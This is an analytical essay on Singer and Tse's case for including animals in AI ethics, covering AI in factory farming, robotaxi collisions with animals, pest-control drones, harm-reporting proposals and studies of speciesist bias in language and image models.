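# Singer and Tse's case for including animals in AI ethics and alignment

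## The argument of the 2022 paper

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies moral questions about the design and use of artificial intelligence. Most of its familiar topics, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, concern AI's effects on people. In July 2022 the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse published *AI ethics: the case for including animals* in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They conclude that the field must also consider AI's effects on animals, by which they mean all animals other than humans. Some discussion of AI and endangered species or ecosystems already existed, but Singer and Tse focus on how individual animals fare, such as a particular hen or possum.

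Singer has argued for the moral claims of animals since his book *Animal Liberation* (1975), but the 2022 paper was his first on AI. Tse, posting as Fai (2022), announced it on an online forum and wrote that it was his first published paper and came out of a year of research. Two centres at Princeton University, one for human values and one for information technology policy, funded the project. Tse came to the subject through a 2021 fellowship in animal ethics for AI and then worked for Singer at Princeton, according to Nautilus' author page *Tse Yip Fai*. He has since become a doctoral student in Singapore.

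The argument runs in four steps:

1. Animals matter morally, at least to some degree.
2. AI systems do in fact affect animals.
3. These effects are vast in scale and severe, and therefore important.
4. So AI ethics needs to consider the effects of AI on animals.

### Why animals count

Singer and Tse begin their case for the first step with sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Vertebrates share much of their evolutionary history with humans and have similar nervous systems. They also react as humans do to things that would hurt a human, and painkillers weaken or stop the reaction. Singer and Tse take this as strong evidence that vertebrates feel pain. They are nearly as confident about octopuses, which are distant relatives of ours but show clear signs of intelligence and sensitivity to pain. They think crabs and lobsters are probably sentient, and they leave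 the question open for other invertebrates.

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Singer and Tse hold that sentience is enough for this. A sentient animal can be wronged even if it is not a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly. To decide how much the animal's interests should count, they apply a principle Singer has defended for decades, equal consideration of similar interests. If a cut hurts an animal, as far as anyone can tell, as much as a similar cut would hurt a human, then the two have a similar interest in not being cut, and that interest deserves the same weight in both. Giving the animal's interest less weight merely because of its species is speciesism. Singer and Tse use a word that resembles "racism" and "sexism" because they think the wrong is of the same kind.

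The principle applies only to similar interests, and it does not imply that all lives are equally valuable. Singer and Tse explicitly say that one being may have a stronger interest in continuing to live than another.

Some philosophers who are sympathetic to animals have resisted the comparison with racism. In 2016 Shelly Kagan argued in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* that Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. A person might believe on reflection that human interests count for more, and might support that view with moral intuitions, as people do for many other moral views. Kagan also doubted that most people are speciesists. They would presumably care about a rational, self-aware visitor from another planet, so they seem to favour personhood rather than membership of the human species. To account for humans who lack those capacities, he suggested that people also give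 extra weight to beings who could have been persons. He thought this view, which he called modal personism, was worth taking seriously, but he was not sure that anyone could defend it. Singer replied in the same journal that year that Kagan had misconstrued both his argument against speciesism and the principle of equal consideration. He also rejected modal personism as a justification for the way people treat animals. The example of the cut raises a difficulty for modal personism, because it is hard to see why what a being could have been should change how much its present pain matters.

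Singer and Tse's argument does not depend on settling that dispute. They assume equal consideration in what follows, but they add that their argument is relevant to anyone who thinks that animal interests matter to some extent. This is because the interests at stake are often very unequal. An animal may suffer weeks of chronic pain so that a person can have a slightly cheaper meal. A reader who counts a chicken's pain at a tenth of a similar human pain can still find this indefensible, especially when the chickens number in the billions. Singer and Tse point out that even philosophers who firmly reject animal rights, such as Roger Scruton, condemn factory farming. They also cite Kagan's later book, *How to Count Animals* (2019), to support their own judgement that factory farming is wrong.

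The claim can only be weakened so far, however. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, discuss an attitude that the philosopher Mary Midgley called relative dismissal: animals have some moral value, but so little that human concerns almost always override it. Someone with this attitude accepts that animals matter "to some degree" but can still ignore them in practice. Coghlan and colleagues answer that most people's considered judgements give sentient animals more than marginal value, since most people would want a much weightier reason for injuring a dog than for injuring a jellyfish (which they assume not to be sentient). They add that helping animals need not conflict with human interests, because intensive farming also raises the risk of pandemics and worsens climate change. These are good replies, but they are additional premises. Singer and Tse's conclusion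 requires animal suffering to have enough weight to compete with ordinary human conveniences, though still far less than equal weight.

### Three routes from AI to animals

Singer and Tse define AI broadly to include search engines, recommendation algorithms and older rule-based programs as well as machine learning. They then distinguish three ways these systems affect animals.

Some systems affect animals by design. In a chicken shed, an AI system may collect data about the birds and their surroundings and then alter the conditions in which they live. Other systems come into contact with animals without their designers intending it. Engineers train household robots to avoid hurting the owner's pets, but a robot may also run into another animal that has wandered into the house. Still other systems affect animals without any contact. A video platform's algorithm may recommend films of cruelty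 to animals, which increases demand for them and encourages people to make more.

Indirect effects can also be good. For example, AI that predicts whether a chemical is toxic could spare animals from painful tests. The classification covers both harms and benefits, and the paper relies on its case studies of farms, cars and drones to show that the effects are large. Singer and Tse expect the number of animals affected each year to reach tens or even hundreds of billions.

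### The premise that the paper leaves out

Even if all this is true, the conclusion does not follow. The third step is that AI affects animals on a large scale, and the fourth is that specialists in AI ethics should deal with those effects. A critic could accept everything in the paper about chickens and reply that they are a matter for animal ethics, or for the people who regulate farms. To get from the third step to the fourth, Singer and Tse need a premise that they never state, such as that a field of ethics should cover every important moral effect of its subject.

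Their 2023 slides, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, widen the gap by leaving out the step about scale and severity. In them, Singer and Tse argue only that if animals matter morally and AI affects them, AI ethics should care about them. The missing premise would then have to cover any effect, however slight, on any being that matters.

The premise is demanding as it stands, because AI is entering nearly every industry, and an AI ethics that had to cover every important consequence in each would have no boundaries. But the paper also supports a narrower premise. Singer and Tse hold that those who develop and sell a technology, and sometimes those who use it, are responsible for its reasonably foreseeable effects, as in the debate over fossil fuels. They also give a reason why this responsibility should fall on AI developers in particular. If a domestic robot bumps painfully into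 a baby while the parents are out of the room, the baby cannot report it, but nobody would say the harm is acceptable just because no one found out. Animals are nearly always in the same position. Often the only reliable way to discover such harms is to design the robot to detect, record and report them, which only its makers can do.

*Seen but overlooked* (Giersberg, 2026) applies a test from the AI ethics literature that leads to a similar conclusion. Under this test, a question belongs to AI ethics if AI makes new concepts necessary, or if AI makes an old question more urgent or raises its stakes. Giersberg thinks animal welfare can qualify on the second ground, because philosophers understand the concepts well enough but AI may bring different or more severe threats. The argument therefore doesn't need the sweeping premise. Without it, the argument supports the more modest conclusion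 that AI ethics should cover the effects on animals that AI creates, worsens or makes newly avoidable. That seems to be enough for most of the cases Singer and Tse care about, though whether it covers the more remote indirect effects is debatable.

Including animals is also a matter of consistency. Researchers in AI ethics already discuss whether machines might one day be conscious and what people would owe them. According to the slides, they mention the welfare of such machines far more often than the welfare of animals. Since the field already considers conscious machines, which may never exist, it can hardly claim that sentience as such is outside its scope.

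### How little attention animals had received

Singer and Tse did not rest the charge of neglect on impressions. They looked at research papers, university courses and published statements of principle.

Singer and Tse reviewed hundreds of papers in AI ethics and neighbouring fields, including AI alignment and governance, and found four that discussed the ethics of AI's effects on animals in a general way. One was Oliver Bendel's 2018 paper on animal-friendly machines. The other three appeared in 2021. Ziesche argued in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* that it is speciesist to align AI with human values alone. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum surveyed the place of nonhumans in AI ethics, and Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff gave an overview of the role of animals in AI research and its applications. Singer and Tse also found many papers on how to use AI in factory farms, but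 did not count them because they were looking for ethical discussion. Outside AI ethics, they found one organised group with related concerns, the researchers in animal-computer interaction, for whom Clara Mancini had written a manifesto in 2011.

Singer and Tse describe their paper as the first to argue for the general principle that AI ethics should include animals because animals can suffer or enjoy their lives. This is true only on a narrow reading. Ziesche had already appealed to speciesism, and Owe (2021), summarising *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, had written that it is arguably an unfair bias to value something for its own sake in humans but not in other beings. The 2022 paper added the focus on suffering and a much fuller account of how AI might cause it.

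To find courses, Singer and Tse started with Casey Fiesler's open spreadsheet of technology ethics syllabuses, then searched Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu for courses on AI, data and computer ethics. They kept the 71 courses that dealt with AI and whose lecture slides or class-by-class syllabus they could open. One touched on AI in wildlife preservation, and none discussed the welfare of individual animals. They also read 68 statements on AI ethics from governments, companies and other organisations. Two included animals in their scope by mentioning effects on "sentient beings". About a fifth gave humans a central place among sentient beings or implied that only humans matter.

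These figures have limits. The authors could assess courses only in English and Chinese, and no Chinese course made its materials accessible, so the finding about teaching effectively covers only English-language courses with materials online. A syllabus also won't include an example that a lecturer brings up only in class. The total number of papers is given only as "hundreds", so any proportion based on it is imprecise.

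The counts in the 2023 slides also differ. Singer and Tse report no discussion of animals in 77 courses, some discussion in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and one statement out of 72 that included animals, from the government of Serbia. The Serbian guidelines date from March 2023, after the paper came out, so the two statements in the earlier count must have been dropped from the later one. The slides give no reason. Perhaps Singer and Tse had stopped counting the phrase "sentient beings" and now required a mention of animals. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as including animals. On another slide, they argue that the United Nations' principles on AI already include animals implicitly, because the principles rule out causing harm and making an animal suffer harms it. Explicit attention to animals was rare on all of these counts.

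Owe and Baum's survey supports that conclusion from separate material. They asked more broadly whether a text gives moral consideration to nonhumans of any kind, which could mean animals, ecosystems or AI itself. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports no such attention in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles and 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The same was true of most chapters in two books: 38 out of 44 in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and 13 out of 17 in another anthology. About a tenth of the sets of principles therefore gave some attention to nonhumans, whereas 3 per cent of the statements Singer and Tse examined covered sentient beings. One would expect Owe and Baum's figure to be higher, because they counted much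 more. In the two books, all the dedicated attention went to the moral status of AI.

By 2026 AI ethics guidelines paid slightly more attention to animals. Coghlan and colleagues review the best-known guidelines, though they make no new count. They find no explicit reference to animals in the G20's, and say that Microsoft's and Google's typically leave out animal protection too. Those of the Australian government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, refer to the environment or the planet, but guidelines can do that and still ignore animals as individuals. UNESCO mentions animal welfare in a preamble. The Montréal Declaration, which grew out of citizen deliberations in 2017, goes much further by requiring in its first principle that AI permit the well-being of "all sentient beings" to grow.

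The draft of the European Union's 2019 AI guidelines had a sentence about harm to animals that, as Ziesche noticed, was missing from the final version. But the final version did include a request that developers consider risks "to the environment or to animals", which Coghlan and colleagues quote. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not mention animals. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, issued in 2025, lists risks to "non-human welfare" among the examples of systemic risk that companies should identify. Coghlan and colleagues trace that entry partly to the 2019 guidelines. They use it to answer critics who regard voluntary guidelines as a way for companies to look ethical while avoiding regulation. They argue that a line in a document without legal force can later be included in one that companies use to comply with the law.

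Practice has changed less. Giersberg, who works in a faculty of veterinary medicine, observes that when people in animal agriculture discuss fairness, trust and privacy in AI, they are thinking of the humans who use the technology, not the animals.

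## Factory farms, self-driving cars and drones

Singer and Tse's claim that AI affects animals on a vast scale rests mainly on factory farming, which by their figures raises and kills more than 70 billion mammals and birds and nearly 100 billion fish each year. These figures cover all factory-farmed animals, but in 2022 AI was only beginning to reach farms. Singer and Tse expected it to become common there, perhaps standard, within a decade or two, so the totals are better read as the number of animals AI could eventually affect. Self-driving cars and drones affect fewer animals, but they show more clearly what developers could do differently.

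### Healthier animals in fuller sheds

On farms that use AI, cameras, microphones and other sensors track the animals' temperature, weight, growth and calls, and some can detect parasites, ulcers and injuries. Machine learning models relate these measurements to rates of disease, death and growth, so that coughing or a loss of appetite, for example, can serve as an early sign of illness. The system may recommend medicine, extra feed or killing. Some systems also act on the animals directly, by shocking grazing animals that reach the edge of their area, clipping marks into bodies, or catching and separating individuals. On fish farms, which Singer and Tse discuss in an essay for the magazine *Noema*, software can also learn what the most successful farmers know but cannot put into words.

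The companies that make these systems can point out that they detect illness and injury sooner, so an animal spends less time in pain before someone treats it. Fewer workers handle the animals, which matters because undercover films have shown some workers treating them with sadistic brutality. Food may also become cheaper and safer.

Singer and Tse accept that AI may bring benefits of this kind, but much of the suffering on farms has other causes. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that their immature legs hurt for the last weeks of their lives, and better monitoring doesn't prevent that. Farms can also respond to early detection of disease by killing animals instead of treating them. In *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025), they point out that a stressed animal may keep growing, laying eggs or giving milk, so a system that looks for lost output can miss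 the stress.

Their main reply is that healthier animals can be crowded more tightly. Disease limits how many animals a farm can pack into a shed, because one outbreak can spread to all of them. If AI catches outbreaks early, farmers can fit more animals in the same space, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. According to the *Noema* essay, several AI companies openly advertise this as a benefit of their systems.

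The essay compares AI with antibacterial drugs. In the 1930s Bayer marketed the drug Prontosil to British livestock farmers, and in 1948 Merck obtained a licence in the United States to add another, sulfaquinoxaline, to poultry feed. Such drugs reduced deaths and made animals grow faster, which seemed to benefit the animals too. But farmers had kept flocks and herds small partly because infection could wipe out a large one. With that danger reduced, they kept more animals in more crowded and dirtier conditions. Singer and Tse conclude that the drugs contributed greatly to the shift to factory farming, and that the harm from this shift far outweighed the early gains.

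Singer and Tse's direct evidence for the link is the website of Wessels, a farm dating from the 1920s, which credits antibiotics with the growth in the size of herds and flocks. One farm's account cannot show how much the drugs contributed, since better breeding, cheap grain and vitamin supplements also helped farms move indoors in the same period. The mechanism is still plausible, and the European Union's 2007 directive on meat chickens made it part of the law. The directive allowed 33 kilograms of live bird per square metre, or up to 42 if the farmer met further conditions, including a low death rate over at least seven consecutive flocks. Software that prevents deaths could therefore help a farmer qualify to stock a shed more densely, though not above the 42-kilogram limit, however healthy the birds were.

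More efficient farms can also sell meat more cheaply. People then buy more of it, which makes it harder for companies to sell substitutes such as plant-based meat or cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. AI helps these companies too. The food company NotCo, for example, uses machine learning to find combinations of plant ingredients that match the taste of animal products. Whether farms or makers of substitutes gain depends on whose costs fall faster.

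Crowding makes each animal's life worse, and cheaper meat increases the number of animals. An increase in numbers can cancel a gain in welfare. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI reduces the average farmed animal's suffering by 10% and the number of animals rises by 20%. Total suffering then rises by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The break-even point is a rise in numbers of about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11. If AI halved each animal's suffering, the number of animals would have to double for total suffering to return to its original level.

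Even an 11% rise in sales is a lot to expect from cheaper meat. If sales rise by 7% for every 10% cut in price, which is plausible for meat, AI would have to cut prices by about 16%. So lower prices alone would probably not cancel a substantial improvement in welfare. Singer and Tse's argument depends on crowding to keep the improvement small or reverse it.

Whether crowding does so is an empirical matter. Singer and Tse support the prediction with history, incentives and advertisements, not measurements of welfare and stocking density on farms before and after AI arrived. They added no such measurements when they restated the argument in Nautilus in December 2025. But the industry's case has a similar weakness. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, cite research from 2022 to support their view that the real-world accuracy and benefit of automated welfare monitoring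 are largely unestablished. A model may learn from mislabelled data, or miss a sign of distress that an experienced farmer would notice. They also worry that farms will define welfare as whatever the sensors measure, which is likely to be health and performance.

Singer and Tse conclude that AI companies should stay out of projects that directly help factory farming and work on substitutes instead. They answer the objection that the industry is legal and lucrative by arguing that it may fall out of favor, as tobacco and coal have, and damage its suppliers' reputations. Refusing would also deny the animals now in the sheds earlier treatment, but they treat refusal as clearly justified despite this moral drawback. Someone who doubts that the technology would lead to more crowding could reasonably prefer to supply it on condition that the farm keeps no more animals than before.

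### What a car could avoid

Singer and Tse cite estimates that human drivers kill 89 to 340 million birds a year on roads in the United States and 39,605 medium-sized and large mammals a year in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Many of the animals do not die at once, and some drag themselves to the roadside and suffer for hours or days. In *Life matters*, the DT Next version of their column on self-driving cars, they also mention the mates that a dead animal leaves behind and the young that may starve.

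Singer and Tse argue that hitting animals was always an ethical problem, even when people did the driving. Drivers could have slowed down, or stayed off the road at dusk and at night, when more animals are about, and their failure even to consider this suggests that they did not much care. A human driver often cannot react in time to an animal that runs into the road, but a computer with good cameras may be able to. Singer and Tse think that once a company can spare animals with little sacrifice by people, failing to do so would be indefensible. They want the industry to act early, because self-driving is probably the last form of driving there will be, and a norm of ignoring animals would be hard to undo.

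The condition about little cost matters because a car that brakes hard for a squirrel may be hit from behind. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has said that its software is designed to account for the danger that braking or swerving for small animals such as chipmunks and birds can create.

The duty is also hard to limit. Tens or even hundreds of millions of crabs may cross the roads in Colombia, in Cuba and on Christmas Island during seasonal migrations, and a short drive can kill or injure hundreds. Singer and Tse are less sure about crabs' sentience than about vertebrates', but they think the numbers make up for the doubt. Even if there were only one chance in ten that crabs feel pain, crushing 500 of them would be as bad in expectation as crushing 50 animals certain to feel it. They conclude that a self-driving car should refuse to drive over the crabs, whether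 or not the law allows it.

Car cameras barely capture insects and small birds, reptiles and amphibians, so taking them into account is difficult in practice. Singer and Tse add that the computation a system needs may grow exponentially with the number of beings it considers, and that it may have less than a second to decide. This objection seems stronger against predicting how a whole swarm will move than against recognising one more kind of animal.

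Singer and Tse expect that few people would buy a car that refused to take them where they may lawfully go, so a company that built one would lose out to less scrupulous rivals. They concede that commercial AI cannot get too far ahead of its buyers' ethical views, and that the industry should begin with animals that are easy to identify. This fits badly with what they say about the crabs, since a car that stops for a migration is the kind they expect few people to buy.

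Regulation could reduce the tension, and Singer and Tse (2023) make this argument for risks to humans in *Self-driving cars and AI ethics*. They observe that buyers in an unregulated market will choose cars that protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and that only a rule binding every manufacturer can prevent this. The same reasoning would apply to animals, but Singer and Tse only ask which animals cars should avoid and do not propose a rule. Christmas Island's administration takes a simpler approach to protecting its crabs by closing some of the roads.

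Buyers seem to care more about some animals, at least pets, than the concession implies. In early October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. because the company is "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*). Tesla relies on cameras, which need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Waymo's newest cars also carry six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Its roughly 4,000 vehicles run all night. About a week later, while promoting an update meant to help Tesla's cars detect animals at night, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*).

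If Tesla is limiting its robotaxi service at night to protect kittens, as Elon Musk says, it is doing what Singer and Tse thought the market would punish. But Musk's explanation may be incomplete. Potter notes in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that US regulators are investigating crashes involving Tesla's driving software in poor visibility. If the cameras miss cats, they may well miss other things too.

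The insult to Waymo had some basis. In October 2025 one of its cars killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, and another soon hit a small unleashed dog, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo's cars hit at least 14 animals between mid-2021 and December 2025 and killed five, according to No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*. The Center, an American campaign group, called for a law requiring autonomous vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals, and quoted the 2022 paper in support. But it misread the paper by presenting cats as one of the animals that carmakers had chosen not to protect. Singer and Tse had listed dogs and cats, along with large animals such as moose, as the exceptions.

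NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, has reports of more collisions in 2026. In January a Waymo slowed for a raccoon in Texas but still hit it, and in May another hit a deer at 48 miles an hour in Burlingame, California.

None of this shows whether robotaxis are better or worse for animals than human drivers are. Fourteen is far fewer than the 5.4 million cats that drivers hit each year, by an estimate repeated in Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*, but human drivers also cover vastly more miles and seldom report such collisions. The best comparison is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But it counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which leaves out most animals because hardly anyone reports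 hitting one as small as a squirrel.

### Drones that kill on purpose

Some AI is built to kill animals, unlike self-driving cars, which hit them by accident. In their 2022 paper, Singer and Tse give the example of Aeronavics, a New Zealand company that was developing an autonomous drone to find possums and drop poison for them. They note that the same animal is native to Australia and protected there. They thought the technology affected few animals at the time but could spread around the world.

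Singer and Tse do not argue that killing possums is wrong in itself. If people consider it necessary, Singer and Tse ask that a drone that shoots aim at the head, because an animal shot in the body may take a long time to die. A drone that uses poison should deliver it precisely, so that it affects as few other animals as possible. The condition for poison is oddly weaker, because it protects other animals but does not require that the possum die quickly.

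Conservationists have serious reasons for wanting to eliminate possums from New Zealand. The country's only native land mammals are bats, so its birds evolved with few defences against mammals that climb trees and hunt by smell. Possums, which settlers brought over for their fur, strip native trees and eat eggs and chicks. In 2016 the government set a goal of eradicating possums, rats and stoats by 2050, and much of the current control uses helicopters to scatter poisoned bait over forests. Drones, like self-driving cars, should be compared with what people already do, and a drone that places bait beside a possum it has identified might poison far fewer other animals than a helicopter drop does.

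Someone who counts the suffering of individuals need not favour protecting the possum, since the chicks it eats can suffer too. Singer and Tse do not weigh the possum's suffering against the chicks'. That would be hard to do, and many conservationists would reject the comparison because they value the survival of a species for its own sake. Coghlan and Parker describe similar systems that recognise feral animals, then trap them or spray them with poison, and release or ignore other species. They count the deaths of target animals as harms even when the purpose is good, along with the deaths of misidentified animals and the distress of surviving companions.

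By December 2025, Singer and Tse had switched to the present tense, writing in Nautilus that some people use AI-controlled drones to identify and kill "invasive" or "pest" animals. They name no operator and give no figures.

### Finding the harm and answering for it

Singer and Tse propose that AI systems detect, record and report harm to animals. The makers of a system would have to predict the kinds of harm it might cause and keep checking its records for kinds they had missed, such as cries, blood or video that fits no known category. Vets and specialists in animal behaviour could help. Because companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures, Singer and Tse say the reports should also go to regulators, animal protection groups and the animals' owners. For factory farms, they also propose reporting to consumers of the products and carrying out unannounced inspections.

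American road regulation already does a small part of this. Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the form records "Animal" as what the vehicle hit, as in a report published by NHTSA (2026). But that report's injury entry is "Property Damage. No Injured Reported". The wording is the same for the deer and the raccoon, and for a domestic animal that a Waymo hit in Los Angeles in May 2026, in the report held by NHTSA. The injury entry evidently counts only people. Adding the species and what happened to the animal would take little effort, although it would not reveal collisions with animals too small for the car to detect.

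Farms have no comparable system, but workers sometimes see something they cannot stand and report it to an animal welfare organisation. Singer and Tse observe in Nautilus that a fully automated farm may have nobody left to do so. Under the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare Act, "a person" commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to meet the needs of an animal for which he is responsible. Singer and Tse suggest that if machines control everything on the farm, no one may be legally responsible.

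The gap is probably narrower than that. In English law a company can count as a person, and the Act treats an animal's owner as always responsible for it, so a business that replaced all its staff with machines would still be responsible for the chickens it owned. But it would be harder to prove that the business had failed to take reasonable steps, especially if it had bought a reputable system that had reported no problems. The loss of witnesses therefore looks like the more serious problem, and it strengthens the case for inspections.

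Both worries concern harms that someone has already thought of, while Coghlan and Parker look for harms that people overlook. They adapt a classification by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser, sorting harms by whether anyone intends them, whether society accepts them and how direct they are.

| Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Intentional, and illegal or condemned | Poachers try to hack tracking data to find protected tigers |
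| Intentional, but legal or accepted | Farm AI makes closer confinement possible |
| Unintentional and direct | Volvo's software, trained in the northern hemisphere, is confused by hopping kangaroos |
| Unintentional and indirect | The energy use and electronic waste of AI damage habitats |
| Forgone benefits | Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other work pays better |

The same collision can belong in different rows, depending on what the car's designers considered. If the car hits small animals because its designers never thought of them, the harm is unintentional. If they decided to ignore small animals for the sake of speed, Coghlan and Parker class the harm as intentional but accepted. As collisions attract publicity, carmakers will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the harm.

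The framework is deliberately neutral about how much animals matter and what is good for them. People who disagree on these questions can therefore all use it, but it doesn't settle some cases. Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that keeps animals closely confined but gives them many pleasures and little pain. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter might approve, while someone who also values free movement, choice and companionship would call it an impoverished life.

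Leonie Bossert replied in *Benefitting Nonhuman Animals with AI* (2023) that people should not only avoid harming animals but also use AI to give them good lives. She showed how the five categories could classify benefits as well as harms. She feared that a framework built around harm would encourage too narrow a view of animals.

Coghlan and Parker (2024), in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, welcome the addition but defend starting from harm. Their idea of harm already includes the loss of good things such as play and company. Laws on AI increasingly require companies to assess risks, so a list of harms is easier to use. They also suspect that developers will exaggerate the benefits of AI for animals, a fair warning given how farm systems are marketed. Finally, they argue that a technology company may have no special duty to benefit animals but normally has a strong duty not to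 harm them. They acknowledge that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, may reject that distinction. Singer is a utilitarian, and the 2022 paper accordingly treats a carmaker's failure to use a cheap means of sparing animals as wrong in itself.

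## Whether AI models are biased against animals

AI systems that have no direct contact with animals may still influence how people treat them. In their 2022 paper, Singer and Tse argued that systems trained on human text will learn speciesism from it and pass it on to users. Their example was Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained to answer moral questions, using a large collection of people's everyday moral judgements. Delphi answered that killing a dog is wrong and killing a pig is okay.

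*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert et al., 2022), which Singer and Tse co-wrote, gives a longer list of Delphi's answers. In these answers, killing a dog was wrong even "if it is culturally accepted", while killing a pig was okay even if it had lived a miserable life in a factory farm. But killing a pig on the street was cruel, and killing a fish was bad, although it was okay to "harvest fish".

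Comparing a dog with a pig is a better test of speciesism than comparing a dog with a human, because dogs and pigs have similar capacities. But the answers about the street and the fish suggest that Delphi was responding to whether a killing sounded customary, not only to the species. The test used 22 short prompts, with one reported answer to each. This shows that a system built to give moral advice could answer this way, but not how often it would do so or whether rewording the prompts would change its answers.

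### The companion study

Hagendorff and colleagues also examined image collections that researchers use to train image recognition models. ImageNet, COCO and Open Images mostly show cows, pigs and chickens outdoors, although most of these animals live on crowded farms. To see whether this affects recognition, the team gathered 100 pictures each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, and tested five models trained on ImageNet. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals. For four, the difference in accuracy ranged from 21% to 46%. The fifth, Vision Transformer, was the least affected.

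The team next examined word associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In an embedding called GloVe, words for farmed animals were mostly closer to words such as "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", and words for other animals were closer to "cute" and "love". The team also measured how close various nouns were to 20 favourable adjectives in embeddings built from Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter. Words for humans were closest, followed by words for dogs, dolphins and other animals that people seldom farm, and then by words for farmed animals.

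These embeddings give each word a single list of numbers, even if it has several meanings. The numbers for "chicken" therefore reflect its use for the bird, the meat and a coward, so some of the associations the study measured are with food and insults. One could answer that using animals' names as insults is part of the attitude being studied.

The team then asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, what various animals are good for. Its answers were companionship, hunting, herding and protection for dogs, and pork, bacon, ham and sausages for pigs. The prompt included four sample answers, one of which listed wool and meat for sheep, so it partly suggested this kind of answer. In another test, the researchers described a farmed animal and another animal together, such as a pig and a dog playing in a meadow, and asked which should be confined, which is slaughtered and which looks ugly. Across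 nine descriptions, GPT-3 named only the farmed animal seven times for confinement, seven times for slaughter and four times for ugliness. People do slaughter pigs far more often than dogs, but nothing in the descriptions gave a reason to call the pig uglier.

Hagendorff and colleagues suspected that search engines and shopping sites also reinforce speciesism, for instance by directing people who want to help animals to charities for cats and dogs. They could not test this because companies keep those systems secret.

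### Arandjelović's critique and the reply

Ognjen Arandjelović, who works on computer vision and philosophy, published a short critique in the same journal in 2023. He found the results interesting but called the interpretation prejudiced. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2023) answered in a paper also titled *Speciesist bias in AI*.

Arandjelović's basic complaint was that the study assumed that treating species differently is unjust. He argued that even if two animals are equally intelligent and feel pain equally, their circumstances, including people's attitudes to them, may differ in ways that justify different treatment. For example, killing a dog may cause its owner grief, while usually nobody grieves when a pig is killed.

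Hagendorff and colleagues reply that they never objected to all unequal treatment, and they quote their statement that different capacities matter morally. This corrects the charge but doesn't address the argument, which concerned animals with the same capacities. They acknowledge that they and Arandjelović understand speciesism differently, but they don't pursue the difference. They could have argued that an owner's grief is a reason not to kill a dog that someone loves, without making a pig's pain matter less.

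Arandjelović observed that the image collections also leave out people defecating or torturing one another, and that nobody concludes from this that they misrepresent humanity. Researchers assembled them to test how well algorithms handle clutter or unusual poses, not to document how animals live. The authors reply that leaving out torture does not make people less willing to oppose it, whereas pictures of hens on grass support the industry's advertising and keep shoppers from learning how hens live. That is plausible for advertising, but few shoppers see a training set, so the effect would have to come through image search or image generators, which the study did not test.

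Arandjelović is most convincing on the recognition test. Most outdoor light comes from the sun, whereas in a shed, several nearby lamps and light reflected from the walls make an animal harder to recognise. There is probably also more clutter to hide it. The models could therefore do worse on the indoor pictures even if they had learned from a perfectly balanced collection. He added that Vision Transformer, the most sophisticated of the five models, showed practically no gap, as one would expect if the indoor pictures were just harder for weaker models.

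Singer and Tse do not rule this explanation out, and they do not discuss Vision Transformer. They argue that the gap matters whatever its cause. Face recognition works less well on black people, and specialists regard this as a bias to be fixed, whether or not lighting and cameras explain it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an error in face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person, while a hen loses little when a general-purpose model fails to label her as a hen. The systems that monitor hens are trained on pictures taken on farms. A control comparing dogs in parks with dogs in kennels would have helped more. If accuracy fell just as much for the dogs in kennels, the indoor setting would be the likely cause.

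Arandjelović also denied that "cute" is a judgement of moral worth. He finds a poodle cuter than a tarantula without thinking that the poodle's experiences count for more, and people have bred pets for thousands of years to be cute and affectionate. The authors agree that someone can value an ugly naked mole rat as much as a beautiful caracal. But they found the same pattern with many other words, and they think that constantly associating good qualities with one group can help make it seem morally superior. When Arandjelović cites research that stereotypes matter little once people know an individual, they reply that nobody knows the individual pig they are eating. That is a good reply about stereotypes, but neither side has evidence on whether people who read a model's text come to care less about pigs.

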